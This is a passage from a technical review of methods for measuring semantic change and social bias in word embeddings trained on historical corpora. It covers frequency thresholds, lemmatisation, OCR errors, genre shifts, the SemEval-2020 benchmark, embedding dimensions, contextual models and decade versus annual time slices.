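A threshold set at a constant rate lets in noisier words from smaller corpora, and the difference can be large. Under the earlier formula for chance distance (S = 0.01 and an unweighted window of 2), a word whose use had not changed would appear to shift by 0.86 if it occurred 4 times in each of two periods, and by 0.39 if it occurred 39 times in each. Both counts are exactly at the threshold in Kaiser and colleagues' corpora.

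A third option is to keep a fixed number of the most frequent words, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did with 10,000. This keeps the vocabulary the same size but lets the minimum count vary with the corpus. In the English corpus of 1810–1860, only 25,900 words occur at least 4 times, so a list of the top 100,000 would include words that occur fewer than 4 times. *WordBias* (2021) keeps the 50,000 most frequent words and makes sure that names and other group words are included, but this doesn't make the vectors for rare names more accurate.

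### Thresholds and time slices

Suppose a surname occurs six times a year for a decade, or 60 times in total. With a frequency threshold of 10, it has a vector in the decade model but in none of the ten annual models.

The effect on a bias score can be large. For example, four surnames might have bias scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.12, with the last two occurring six times a year. A decade model includes all four, so the group's average score is 0.07. An annual model leaves out the two rare names, so the average is 0.03. If the rare names later rise to twelve occurrences a year, perhaps because of immigration, the annual score rises to 0.07 although no name's own score has changed.

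Names near the threshold can also appear in some annual models and not others by chance. If a name's count varies randomly around an average of 15 a year, it reaches the threshold of 10 in about 93 per cent of years, so it has about an even chance of appearing in all ten annual models. The counts of real names vary more than this, because one news story can supply most of a year's mentions.

Setting the threshold as a rate would keep the surname in the annual models. In a newspaper with 10 million words a year, a threshold of 10 occurrences per decade is 0.1 per million words, or one occurrence per year. But the name's vector for each year would then be trained on six occurrences. At that count, the formula gives a chance distance of 0.80 between two years, compared with 0.29 between two decades.

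Researchers can instead choose one vocabulary for the whole corpus. Tsakalidis and colleagues did this for their co-occurrence tables, which cover the million most frequent words of 1996–2013. The 2011 table contains about 900 times as many co-occurrences as the 1996 table, so the later years largely determine which words qualify, and a word that was common only in 1996 is unlikely to be included.

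Keeping only words that occur in every slice gives each year the same list, but it favours common, established words. In earlier work, Tsakalidis and colleagues kept words that occurred in every year and also had an entry in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. This left 47,800 words and excluded *facebook*, even though the study was about language on the web. The same rule would remove the names of a group that arrived halfway through the period. If the average shift of the remaining words is small, that may be because the rule excluded the words most likely to change.

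Researchers have a good reason to drop rare names. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, removing selected documents moved the rarest words in the WEAT lists the most, and log frequency accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in how far words moved. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) also finds that measured anti-Black bias predicts racial animus across regions only through the names' frequency.

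*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of each GloVe vector and carries it through to the bias score, so a study can report a wider interval instead of dropping rare surnames. Without such intervals, the simplest safeguard is to use the same word list in every slice, report each word's count in each slice, and recompute the trend without the rare words.

### Case, word forms and phrases

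Converting text to lower case can raise a word's count above the frequency threshold. If the threshold is 10 and *nurse* occurs 8 times and *Nurse* 4 times, both are dropped unless their counts are combined. Lower-casing can also merge different uses of a word. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) found that *Figure* overtook *figure* in English books during the 1960s, probably because scientific works label their charts that way. After lower-casing, the meaning of *figure* would seem to shift from bodies and numbers towards charts. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) keeps capitalized and lower-case forms separate during training, then drops *john* because *John* is more frequent. Neither study measured how much lower-casing alone changes a bias score.

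Lemmatisation reduces words to their dictionary form, so *nurses* counts as *nurse*. In *Do Not Fire the Linguist*, Giulianelli, Kutuzov and Pivovarova (2022) compared SGNS models with and without lemmatisation on nine sets of words that people had rated for semantic shift. Lemmatisation raised the correlation between measured shift and the ratings in seven sets, and the average rose from 0.20 to 0.35. The correlation for Swedish rose the most, from −0.04 to 0.49, while the correlation for Latin fell from 0.25 to 0.11.

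The team lemmatised only the rated words and left their contexts alone, so the results don't show that lemmatising a whole corpus helps. The models without lemmatisation used only the dictionary forms of those words, so much of the gain may come from having more occurrences. The fall in Latin is also hard to interpret, because with 40 words a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16.

Lemmatising the contexts removes grammatical information, which matters most in languages with grammatical gender. In German, for example, the articles in *die Sonne* (the sun, feminine) and *der Mond* (the moon, masculine) can be enough to pull the nouns towards words for women and men, respectively. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compares unprocessed and lemmatised film subtitles in German, Spanish, Dutch and English, with ten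 models for each version. It finds that lemmatisation can weaken both the grammatical associations and the ordinary gender bias. A lower WEAT score after lemmatisation therefore does not prove that grammar alone produced the original score.

Tense has a similar influence. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) avoids lemmatisation partly because many of the nearest neighbours of *implied* were other past-tense verbs. If writers start to use a verb mostly in the past tense, an unlemmatised model has more examples of the past-tense form and a smaller share of the others, while a lemmatised model may show a shift in the verb as a whole.

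Lemmatisers also make mistakes. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, checked the corpora of SemEval-2020 Task 1, a widely used test of semantic shift. They found that the software had turned *landing* into the noun *land* in a sentence about sailors going round an island "without landing", and that it had missed some occurrences of the words under study. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) found that old spellings and scanning errors caused another program to produce dictionary forms that differed from the official ones. Since old spellings are concentrated in the earlier slice, such errors can remove more of a word's occurrences from one period than from the other.

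Joining *mental health* into a single token gives the phrase its own vector, as in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), and removes those occurrences from the training data for *health*. If *mental health* grows from 10 to 40 per cent of all uses of *health*, a model without joined phrases will show *health* moving towards psychology, and a model with them may show no shift. Both results are correct, because the first covers every use of *health* and the second excludes *mental health*.

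The size of these effects depends on the task. In text classification, *On the Role of Text Preprocessing in Neural Network Architectures* (2017) found that the best model's results varied by about ±2.4 per cent depending on how the text was prepared. Simply splitting text into words generally worked as well as lemmatising or joining phrases, except on specialised text such as medical abstracts. A classifier can use every word in a document, so it is probably less sensitive to changes that would affect a bias score for one word.

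### Stop words and downsampling

In the spoken stories analysed in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025), stop words made up about half of all words, so deleting them would roughly double the stretch of text each window covers. Deleting them can also erase differences in meaning. In one example, Cinderella either searches for a slipper inside the castle or looks at one hidden by the castle, and both sentences are reduced to the same five words.

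Common English stop-word lists, such as the one in the Python library NLTK, include *he*, *she*, *his* and *her*. A researcher who applies such a list before training deletes half of the words usually used to measure gender bias, and the bias score then depends on rarer words such as *woman* and *brother*.

Downsampling reduces the influence of frequent words (subsampling) and of distant ones. A program can either drop word pairs at random or give them less weight. Suppose *she* makes up 1 per cent of the text, *nurse* is rare, and the two occur three words apart 80 times. With a window of 5 and the constant t at 0.0001, the distance factor is 0.6 and the frequency factor is √(0.0001/0.01) = 0.1, so each pair gets a weight of 0.06. Weighting counts each pair as 0.06, for a total of 4.8 in every run. Random downsampling keeps each pair with a probability of 6 per cent, so the total also averages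 4.8 but typically varies by about 2 from run to run.

Hellrich and colleagues measured how this affects a word's neighbours by training ten models for each method and comparing the ten nearest neighbours of each of the 1,000 most frequent words. The score is the number of neighbours common to all the models divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Method | Downsampling | American English, 28 million words | News, 550 million | Wikipedia, 1.7 billion |
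|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of PPMI | None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVD of PPMI | Random | 0.324 | 0.654 | 0.714 |
| SVD of PPMI | Weighted | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SGNS | Random | 0.288 | 0.652 | 0.488 |
| GloVe | Weighted | 0.808 | 0.679 | 0.666 |

In SVD, random downsampling causes all of the instability. It reduces stability most in the smallest corpus, which is close in size to the slices that historians use. SGNS and GloVe also start from random vectors, so replacing random downsampling with weighting would not be enough to make them perfectly stable.

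Weighted SVD was not significantly less accurate than SGNS over all the similarity and analogy tests combined. SGNS did better on analogies in the larger corpora, with 67 per cent correct on one Wikipedia test against 48 per cent for weighted SVD. For a small historical corpus, weighted SVD looks like the better choice, though a score of 1.000 means only that the method gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

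### Scanning errors

Most historical corpora come from optical character recognition (OCR), in which software converts scanned pages to text. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) gives the example of *slave* misread as *slove*. The model treats *slove* as a separate word, so *slave* loses an occurrence, and *slove* enters the vocabulary if the error is common enough.

Scanning errors therefore raise the effective threshold. If software misreads a share e of a word's occurrences, the word needs T/(1 − e) real occurrences to reach a threshold of T. Todorov and Colavizza report average word error rates of 15 per cent for their English corpus and 54 per cent for their Dutch one. At those rates, a word needs about 12 real occurrences in English and 22 in Dutch to reach a threshold of 10.

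One study trained models on the scanned and corrected versions of the same texts, then compared each word's neighbours. In French, where software misread 19 per cent of words, the scanned and corrected versions of the best models agreed on over 80 per cent of a word's neighbours when the comparison covered the closest 5 per cent of the vocabulary. In German, where the error rate was 81 per cent, agreement reached that level only when the comparison covered the closest 55 per cent. Scanning errors generally affected PPMI and SGNS less than GloVe.

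Five per cent of a vocabulary can be hundreds of words, so agreement on the ten nearest neighbours could be much lower. The comparison also left out words that occurred fewer than 5 times in either version, so it misses some of the damage from scanning errors. But two SGNS models trained on the same clean text would also disagree somewhat, so scanning errors do not account for the whole difference.

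*From the Paft to the Fiiture* (2019), however, cites a comparison of scanned and corrected text from eighteenth-century books in which several analyses, including count-based word vectors, gave statistically similar results. Moderate error rates probably don't change broad patterns much, but they are more likely to change the neighbours of a single rare word.

A low threshold keeps more misspellings, which is not always bad. Borenstein and colleagues took 110 common misspellings from the Caribbean newspapers and checked whether each had the correct word among its five nearest neighbours. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* also describes the comparison of settings that included this test. In the table, stability is again the overlap of nearest neighbours across five runs.

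| Dimensions | Threshold | Stability | Misspellings in vocabulary | Misspellings matched to correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.59 | 74% | 64% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.65 | 56% | 48% |
| 300 | 20 | 0.55 | 74% | 64% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.61 | 56% | 50% |

Borenstein and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and the ability to handle noisy text, and chose a threshold of 20 with 100 dimensions. Both sides of the trade-off may partly reflect which words remain in the vocabulary. At either threshold, the models matched roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the misspellings still in the vocabulary, so the higher threshold mainly removed misspellings. It also removed rare words from the stability average, so average stability could rise from 0.59 to 0.65 even if no individual word became more stable.

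Splitting words into frequent letter sequences kept 94 per cent of the misspellings in the vocabulary at both thresholds, but the resulting vectors matched only 37 to 41 per cent to the correct word.

Scanning errors distort a historical comparison most when they change over time. Early printers used a long *s* that software reads as *f*. Pechenick and colleagues found that *fame* fell sharply in Google Books between the 1800s and the 1810s while *same* rose. A model trained on books from the 1800s would learn *fame* from many contexts where the printed word was *same*, and the disappearance of these misreadings in later books would look like a large semantic shift. In the Turkish government records studied in *Turkronicles* (2024), the words with the largest measured shifts were scanning errors that persisted from one period to the next.

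Errors don't always decline in later texts. Phan-Tat and colleagues examined 100 lines from each period of the SemEval corpora. Misread words fell from 212 to 90 in Swedish but rose from 2 to 68 in German, where the later text comes from newspapers. The samples are small, but the German increase is large enough to matter.

### A changing mix of texts

The German slices also differ in genre, since the earlier one mixes several and the later one contains only newspapers. In Spanish, Zamora-Reina and colleagues compared old texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, with modern talks, news commentary and political documents. A word can appear to shift in meaning between such slices even if its use within each genre has not changed.

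A small calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose *figure* has one set of contexts in novels and an entirely different set in scientific works, and that each set is equally concentrated. If science supplies a share a of its uses in the first period and b in the second, the cosine between the two periods is

cos = ( (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab ) / ( √((1 − a)² + a²) × √((1 − b)² + b²) )

If science grows from 10 to 40 per cent of uses, the cosine is 0.89 and the measured shift is 0.11. More text or more training runs would not reduce this shift.

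Google Books has this problem. Pechenick and colleagues compared word frequencies between decades and found that scientific writing became steadily more prominent during the twentieth century. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, opening and closing parentheses increased the most, and words such as *model*, *data* and *percent* appeared further down the list. The 2009 version of the fiction collection contained so much medical vocabulary that *patients* was among the words that gained most. *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) also warns of this problem. The 2012 version of the fiction collection largely avoids it.

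Even that collection counts each book once, however many people read it, so a prolific author can have a large influence. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character named Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and *Lanny* occurs more often than *Hitler* for most of the war. *She* also became more common in fiction towards the end of the century. That change in frequency alone could move bias scores, as the experiments with shuffled text showed.

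Google Books also has a threshold that researchers can't change. Google releases counts of sequences of up to five words, but omits those that occur fewer than about 40 times in the whole collection for a language. Pechenick and colleagues explain that this protects authors from being identified. Because most five-word sequences are rare, a word that occurs thousands of times may still lose most of its contexts, and stock phrases are overrepresented in those that remain.

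The cutoff applies to a phrase's total count across all years. A phrase that occurs three times a decade for twenty decades is kept, with 60 occurrences, while one that occurs 30 times in the 1850s and never again is dropped. This favours lasting phrases over short-lived ones and probably hides some real change. It also favours recent language, since the amount of text grows roughly exponentially over time. Lowering the frequency threshold in word2vec cannot restore the dropped contexts.

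### Equal-size samples

Larger slices have less noise, but researchers can remove this difference by drawing a random sample of the same size from each slice. A fixed count is then the same threshold as a fixed rate, and chance shift no longer shrinks as the corpus grows. The slices in the SemEval corpora are already nearly equal in size, with 66.9 and 67.2 million words in the two German slices.

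Taking equal samples from each period can discard most of the text from the larger ones. Borenstein and colleagues had 1,886 newspaper issues from their earliest usable period and 7,453 from the latest, so equal samples would discard about three-quarters of the latest. In the British web archive, cutting 2011 to the size of 1996 would discard 99.9 per cent of the 2011 text. Tsakalidis and colleagues instead left 1996–1999 out of their SGNS models because those years had so little text, but 2011 still had about ten times as many co-occurrences as 2000.

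Hellrich and colleagues also trained models on random samples that left out about 37 per cent of the texts. In the 28-million-word corpus, the correlation of SGNS similarities with human ratings on one test fell from 0.64 to 0.55. In the 550-million-word news corpus, it barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.734. Discarding text therefore does little harm when the smallest slice is still large, but much more in the small corpora where unequal sizes cause the most trouble.

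Drawing several samples from each large slice and averaging the results recovers some of the loss. A slice ten times the size of the smallest one can supply ten separate samples. Each sample has the same expected chance shift as the smallest slice, and the average uses all the text. Rare names are still a problem, because a name with 60 occurrences has only about six in each sample.

Repeated sampling can also make the smallest slice look more reliable than it is. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) found that neighbours agree more when the samples overlap more. If every sample is as large as the smallest slice, each sample from that slice contains all of it, while samples from a large slice may share almost nothing. The slices' stability scores are therefore comparable only if their samples overlap to the same extent.

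Making the slices equal in size does not equalize their mix of texts, because a random sample of a decade that is 40 per cent science will also be about 40 per cent science. Drawing the same number of words from each genre in every slice would remove the 0.11 shift in the *figure* example, but it requires genre labels, and the public Google Books data has none for individual books.

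## Tests against human judgements of semantic shift

A model trained on clean slices of equal size can still rank the wrong words as most changed. Researchers check for this by comparing its ranking with one based on readers' judgements.

### From ratings to a change score

Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) built the most influential benchmark of this kind, *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, which covers English, German, Latin and Swedish. They searched historical dictionaries for words whose meanings had changed between two periods, and matched each with a stable word of the same part of speech and similar frequency. For the three modern languages, they drew up to 100 uses of each word from each period. Native speakers read the uses in pairs and rated how closely the word's meanings in the two uses were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical).

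Zamora-Reina and colleagues used the same scale for Spanish. In one of their old texts, a man calls out to his *servidores* (servants). In a modern text, the writer sends work from an iPhone to a *servidor* (server). A reader can see that the meanings differ without knowing the word's history.

Two hundred uses form 19,900 pairs, so the SemEval annotators rated only some of these pairs, making about 800 judgements per English word. A program then sorted each word's uses into groups, each of which counts as a sense. It treated ratings of 3 or 4 as evidence that two uses belong together and ratings of 1 or 2 as evidence that they don't. It then searched for the grouping that conflicted least with the ratings.

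The change score compares the senses' shares in the two periods. If pᵢ is the share of sense i in the first period, qᵢ its share in the second, and mᵢ the average of the two, then

change = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The score is 0 if each sense has the same share of uses in both periods and 1 if the periods have no sense in common. Schlechtweg and colleagues illustrate it with *cell*. Of 30 early uses, 12 refer to a chamber and 18 to a biological cell. Of 33 later uses, 4 refer to a chamber, 11 to a biological cell and 18 to a phone. That gives a score of 0.60. A word can also score high without gaining or losing a sense. German *Eintagsfliege* (a mayfly, or something short-lived) kept both its main senses, but one rose from 12 uses to 85 and the other fell from 45 to 6, giving a score of 0.66.

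Spearman's rank correlation then compares the human ranking of the words with the model's:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. The formula assumes no ties. If a model swaps the middle two of four words, ρ is 0.8. ρ depends only on the order of the words, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the sizes of shifts are comparable between models with different dimensions.

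| Language | First period | Second period | Words | Highest ρ in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1810–1860 | 1960–2010 | 37 | 0.436 |
| German | 1800–1899 | 1946–1990 | 48 | 0.725 |
| Latin | 200 BC–AD 0 | AD 0–2000 | 40 | 0.462 |
| Swedish | 1790–1830 | 1895–1903 | 31 | 0.604 |

Thirty-three teams entered, and a different team had the highest score in each language. The best average score across the four languages was 0.527, from SGNS with Procrustes alignment. Ranking words by how much their frequency had changed scored −0.083, so the better models were detecting more than frequency change. But some models' scores had a correlation above 0.8 with frequency, even though the organisers had balanced the words for frequency.

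In the modern languages, words with more senses had higher human change scores, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.75. This may not be independent evidence for the law of innovation, one of two proposed laws of semantic change, because the number of senses probably comes from the same groupings as the change score, and a word with a single group must score 0. The benchmark can't test the other law, the law of conformity, because the organisers matched changed and stable words on frequency.

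### Windows and alignment

In *A Wind of Change*, Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019) compared settings on 19 German words in texts from 1750–1799 and 1850–1899. They tested context windows of size 2, 5 and 10 with several kinds of vectors, and all the compressed vectors had 300 dimensions.

The best result, 0.866, came from SGNS with a window of 10 and Procrustes alignment. A window of 5 reached 0.835, and a window of 2 reached 0.825 when the team kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives. That filtering removed about 60 per cent of the text, so a window of 2 then spanned about five words of the original on each side. The 0.825 is therefore not evidence for using a window of 2 on full text. The test used 19 words, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.866 runs from about 0.68 to 0.95, so the differences between these windows could easily be chance.

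The best score for SGNS was 0.866, clearly higher than 0.728 for SVD and 0.670 for PPMI. Averaged over all the settings tried, the three methods scored almost the same, at 0.502, 0.498 and 0.489 respectively. Researchers who choose SGNS for its benchmark results therefore get much of that advantage only with suitable settings.

The alignment method made a larger difference. Average scores for the compressed vectors were 0.618 with Procrustes, 0.468 with a single model in which the test words carried a tag for their period, and 0.254 with no alignment. Without mean-centring, the Procrustes score fell to 0.557. Mean-centring subtracts the average vector of each slice from all its vectors before the rotation, which removes the direction that SGNS vectors share.

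These results conflict with those of Dubossarsky and colleagues, who found that tagging words produced less noise than aligning embeddings. That study used a different task and artificial changes in meaning, so neither result settles which method suits a new corpus.

Schlechtweg and colleagues also ran a shuffled control, in which they mixed the sentences containing each test word across the two periods and retrained. The correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.816 to 0.180, as it should. In a second set of words, which compared general German with cooking texts, shuffling barely changed the correlation, from 0.767 to 0.763. The human ranking in that set was correlated with the words' frequency in the cooking texts, at −0.51. Cutting every word to about 50 occurrences in each corpus lowered the score to 0.576. The shuffled control suggests that most of a high benchmark score can come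 from something other than a difference in meaning.

### The best dimension

Kaiser, Schlechtweg and colleagues (2020), in *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, trained SGNS models on the SemEval corpora with 13 different vector sizes, from 5 to 1,000 dimensions. They compared three ways of making vectors from different periods comparable. The table shows the best number of dimensions for each, with its score in brackets.

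| Method | English | German | Latin | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the second model from the first model's vectors | 10 (0.46) | 50 (0.78) | 80 (0.39) | 300 (0.67) |
| Procrustes | 350 (0.44) | 300 (0.73) | 10 (0.41) | 500 (0.64) |
| One model with tagged words | 10 (0.36) | 50 (0.76) | 10 (0.41) | 500 (0.61) |

With Procrustes, the exact number of dimensions hardly matters above 25, because scores stayed fairly level. Scores with tagged words were also robust at high dimensions, though mostly a little lower. Starting the second model from the first gave the best average once tuned, but its scores dropped steeply in every language as the number of dimensions increased.

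The drop came with a growing frequency bias, since common words get more updates and move further from their starting point. Kaiser and colleagues found that the correlation between measured shift and frequency rose with the dimension and fell with more passes over the text. The correlation disappeared when they fixed the frequency of every test word at 200. They could not explain why a higher dimension makes the bias worse.

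This method's results are also sensitive to other training choices. In *A Wind of Change*, its average correlation on the historical words was −0.017, but that version carried over only the word vectors and started the context vectors at random. Kaiser and colleagues carried over both. They also got better results in Latin and Swedish by training on the later period first, although the training order has nothing to do with how a word's meaning changed.

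The largest corpus, Swedish, had the highest optimal number of dimensions for all three methods, which fits Yin and Shen's prediction that cleaner counts support more dimensions. The German corpus is about ten times the size of the English one and had a higher optimum for two of the methods. Latin is an exception, with the least text but a higher optimum than English for one method.

### Word similarity is a different task

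Researchers often choose an embedding dimension because it does well on tests of word similarity, such as whether *nurse* is closer to *doctor* than to *river*. Those tests compare different words within one model, whereas measuring semantic shift means comparing the same word across two models. The true distance is therefore usually small, and errors from both models and from the alignment add to the measured distance.

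Suppose a common word's true shift is 0.20 and a rare word's is 0.10, and noise adds 0.02 to the first and 0.08 to the second. The measured distances are then 0.22 and 0.18, which rank the words correctly. If extra dimensions double the noise, the distances become 0.24 and 0.26, and the rare word wrongly appears to have shifted more. The same dimensions could still improve results on a similarity test, where real differences between words are larger and the added detail may outweigh the noise.

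In 2021, Kaiser and colleagues tested ways of adjusting vectors after training and found that the best setting for matching similarity ratings was not always the best for measuring semantic shift. One adjustment removes the strongest directions, which partly reflect word frequency. On a standard set of similarity ratings, removing about one direction per 100 dimensions worked best. For German semantic shift, removing any directions in addition to mean-centring lowered the scores. For English, removing three raised the correlation with human judgements by an average of 0.0175. No single number of directions was reliable for both languages.

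### Tuning without an answer key

The 2021 study also tried pre-training, which starts each model from previously learned vectors instead of random numbers. For English, with only about 6.5 million words per period, pre-training on both periods together raised the best Procrustes score from 0.34 to 0.44. Pre-training on 1.9 billion words of modern web text raised it only to 0.35. For German, which had more text per period, pre-training on either kind of text lowered the best Procrustes score from 0.72 to 0.68.

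Another version started both periods' models from the combined model and did not align them further, much as Mendelsohn and colleagues did with the *New York Times*. This reached 0.40 in English and 0.70 in German, so it is reasonable for small slices. But it can lose accuracy at high dimensions, because pre-training on a lot of text produces long vectors. With the large modern corpora, scaling those vectors to length one before the second round of training prevented this loss and removed the frequency bias.

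All these best scores come from settings chosen with the answers known. During the competition, before the answers were public, Kaiser and colleagues entered models with 3 to 8 dimensions and averaged 0.37. The same method reached 0.58 once they could tune it against the answers. The winning team scored 0.53 without that advantage, so the 0.58 does not show that the method would have won.

Small test sets make tuning riskier. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on the 37 English words has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.21 to 0.71. SGNS with Procrustes reached 0.44 on those words in the 2020 study but at most 0.34 without pre-training in the 2021 study, which tried 300 and 500 dimensions but not 350. That difference of 0.10 is larger than most of the score differences between settings that researchers might want to act on.

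A historian with an unlabelled newspaper archive can't rely on the best SemEval setting. For the method that initialises one model from another, the best number of dimensions was 10 for English and 300 for Swedish, and the archive may differ from both corpora in size, genre and spelling. Kaiser and colleagues recommend annotating a small sample of words from the target corpus and tuning on those. The SemEval annotation took about 1,000 hours for 156 words, or roughly six hours per word. With 20 annotated words, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.77. That is enough to reject a setting that fails completely, but not to choose between 100 and 300 dimensions. Without any annotated words, mean-centred Procrustes is the safer choice because its results depend least on the number of dimensions.

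### A vector for each use

Contextual models such as BERT, unlike static ones, can in principle separate a word's senses. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) introduced the first unsupervised method for measuring semantic shift with such models. But in that year's SemEval competition, the best contextual system averaged only 0.374. The organisers suggested that their lemmatised text and shuffled sentences put these models at a disadvantage, and that what the models had learned from other text may have masked historical change.

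By 2022, contextual systems had overtaken SGNS. In Zamora-Reina and colleagues' Spanish competition, the best contextual system scored 0.735 and a standard SGNS model scored 0.543. The teams had to score 4,385 words without knowing which 60 would count, so they couldn't concentrate on a few likely words.

The strongest systems now include models, such as XL-LEXEME, trained on labelled examples to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Annotators do a similar task, which probably explains much of the improvement. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) lists scores of 0.774 for a system called SDML and 0.757 for XL-LEXEME. These are evidently for English, since the score for one 2020 entry matches its English result. The best static model in the table of dimensions reached 0.46 on the same words. *CALE* (2025) matches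 or slightly beats XL-LEXEME in five of six languages. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) cites tests in which BERT-like models outperformed direct prompts to ChatGPT, especially on changes over short periods.

Measuring semantic shift with contextual models requires a formula that turns two sets of vectors into one number. Average pairwise distance is the mean distance across all pairs of early and late uses. Prototype distance averages the vectors in each period and compares the two averages, so it reduces a word to one vector per period, as a static model does. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) proposed matching individual uses across periods instead. Its average minimum distance finds the closest use in the other period for each use and averages those distances in both directions. A second version pairs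 each use with at most one use from the other period.

Matching each use to its nearest counterpart is more sensitive to a new, still rare sense than averaging over all pairs. Suppose early and later uses with the same sense are 0.10 apart on average, and each is 0.02 from its nearest match in the other period. Then 10 per cent of the later uses take on a new sense that is 0.60 from all the early ones. Average pairwise distance rises by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, while average minimum distance more than doubles, from 0.02 to 0.049.

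Goworek and Dubossarsky tested the metrics in seven languages. The best combination used XL-LEXEME, one-to-one matching and vectors reduced by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which a word's uses vary most. It averaged 0.694, compared with 0.635 for average pairwise distance and 0.643 for prototype distance on full vectors.

They also halved the number of dimensions repeatedly, either with PCA or by keeping a random subset of dimensions, and averaged the results over languages and models. The matching metrics stayed near 0.40 down to four dimensions. Average pairwise distance fell to around 0.30, and prototype distance was close to zero under PCA even with a moderate number of dimensions.

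Prototype distance probably collapses mainly because standard PCA first subtracts the average of all the vectors, rather than because it reduces their dimension. Here the vectors represent a word's uses in both periods, so after the subtraction the averages for the two periods must point in exactly opposite directions. Their cosine distance is then 2 for every word, whether or not its meaning changed. The random selections are a fairer test of reducing dimension, and the older metrics also did worse there. Subtracting the average may also explain some of the improvement in matching with PCA. Centring the vectors without removing any dimensions would separate the effect of centring from that of reducing dimension.

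This experiment removes dimensions from a finished model, so it doesn't show how many a static model should have when a researcher trains it.

### Senses and social associations

Even a perfect SemEval score would leave some doubt about studies of social change. The two English periods are a century apart, long enough for words to change a lot. Between adjacent decades, the real shifts are smaller and chance accounts for more of the measured distance, so the best settings may differ. A comparison of two periods also can't show when a change began or whether it reversed.

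The human scores can be wrong as well. Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that the German word *Seminar*, which meant a university department, had come to mean its courses too, but the benchmark lists the word as having neither gained nor lost a sense and ranks it 39th of 48 for change. Only one annotator judged each Latin word, comparing its uses with dictionary definitions.

For research on attitudes, the larger problem is that annotators judge senses. If they compared uses of *homosexual* in the *New York Times* of 1986 and 2015, they would probably rate nearly every pair as identical in meaning, so the word's change score would be close to zero. The benchmark would then penalise a model for detecting new words around it, which is the kind of change Mendelsohn and colleagues were looking for. Tuning on such a benchmark could favour settings that ignore social associations. The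 opposite problem arises when researchers scan a whole vocabulary for new senses. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study in which many of the highest-scoring words reflected differences in topic rather than new senses.

Rodman's hand-coded newspaper articles come closer to what social scientists measure, but bias scores have no benchmark comparable to SemEval. A reader can tell from one sentence whether *servidor* means a servant or a server. But rating pairs of uses for relatedness would not reveal how strongly a newspaper associated nursing with women in the 1950s, because that association is spread across thousands of passages, most of which seem unremarkable on their own.

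## Decade and annual time slices in historical studies

To date a change in a word, researchers compare a series of time slices, whose length often depends on how much text is available. *Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (2020) uses ten-year slices for two historical corpora, five-year slices for two corpora with more text per year, and 30-day slices for a year of Scottish tweets. It calls these lengths arbitrary and notes that the choice can affect the results. Kutuzov and colleagues observe that slices have become shorter as researchers have turned to subtler cultural shifts.

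A decade gives each word about ten times as much text as a year, which reduces noise but mixes together any changes within those ten years. An occupation might have a bias score of 0.10 towards women in eight years of a decade and −0.10 in the other two. If every year has the same amount of text, the decade's score is roughly (8 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.10) / 10, or 0.06, so the decade model shows a modest decline instead of a two-year reversal. If the border between two decades falls between the two unusual years, each decade scores 0.08 and the reversal almost disappears. If both years fall in the same decade but a controversy made the word twice as common in them, they account for a third of its occurrences and the score falls to 0.03.

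Annual models would show the reversal, but with more noise. If each annual score has a standard error of 0.05 from chance, the error for a decade is about 0.016. The drop of 0.20 is four standard errors in either of the two years, while the drop of 0.04 in the decade score is 2.5. A small, lasting drop of 0.04 would be lost in the noise of any single year. Annual scores also give more chances for a false alarm. In 70 years without any change, the lowest score will typically be about 2.4 standard errors below the average, and a historian could probably find an event that seems to explain it.

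### The *People's Daily*, 1950–2019

Ma and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, with the same settings (SGNS, 300 dimensions, a window of 3 and a threshold of 10).

For the analysis by decade, Ma and colleagues took 465 words for personality traits from a database in which present-day readers had rated words from unpleasant to pleasant. They measured a trait's association with women as its average cosine similarity with words such as *female*, *young lady* and *wife*. They then subtracted the trait's association with men, picked the ten traits with the largest difference, and averaged the pleasantness ratings of those ten.

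The average for women was 1.66 in the 1950s and 1.70 in the 1960s, fell to −0.57 in the 1970s, and rose to 1.05 in the 1980s. The traits associated with women in the 1960s included *kind*, *lively* and *innocent*, and those in the 1970s included *evil*, *shameless* and *vulgar*. The average for the poor fell from 1.17 to −0.80 in the 1980s, after China began its market reforms, while the average for ethnic minorities stayed between 1.31 and 1.88 throughout.

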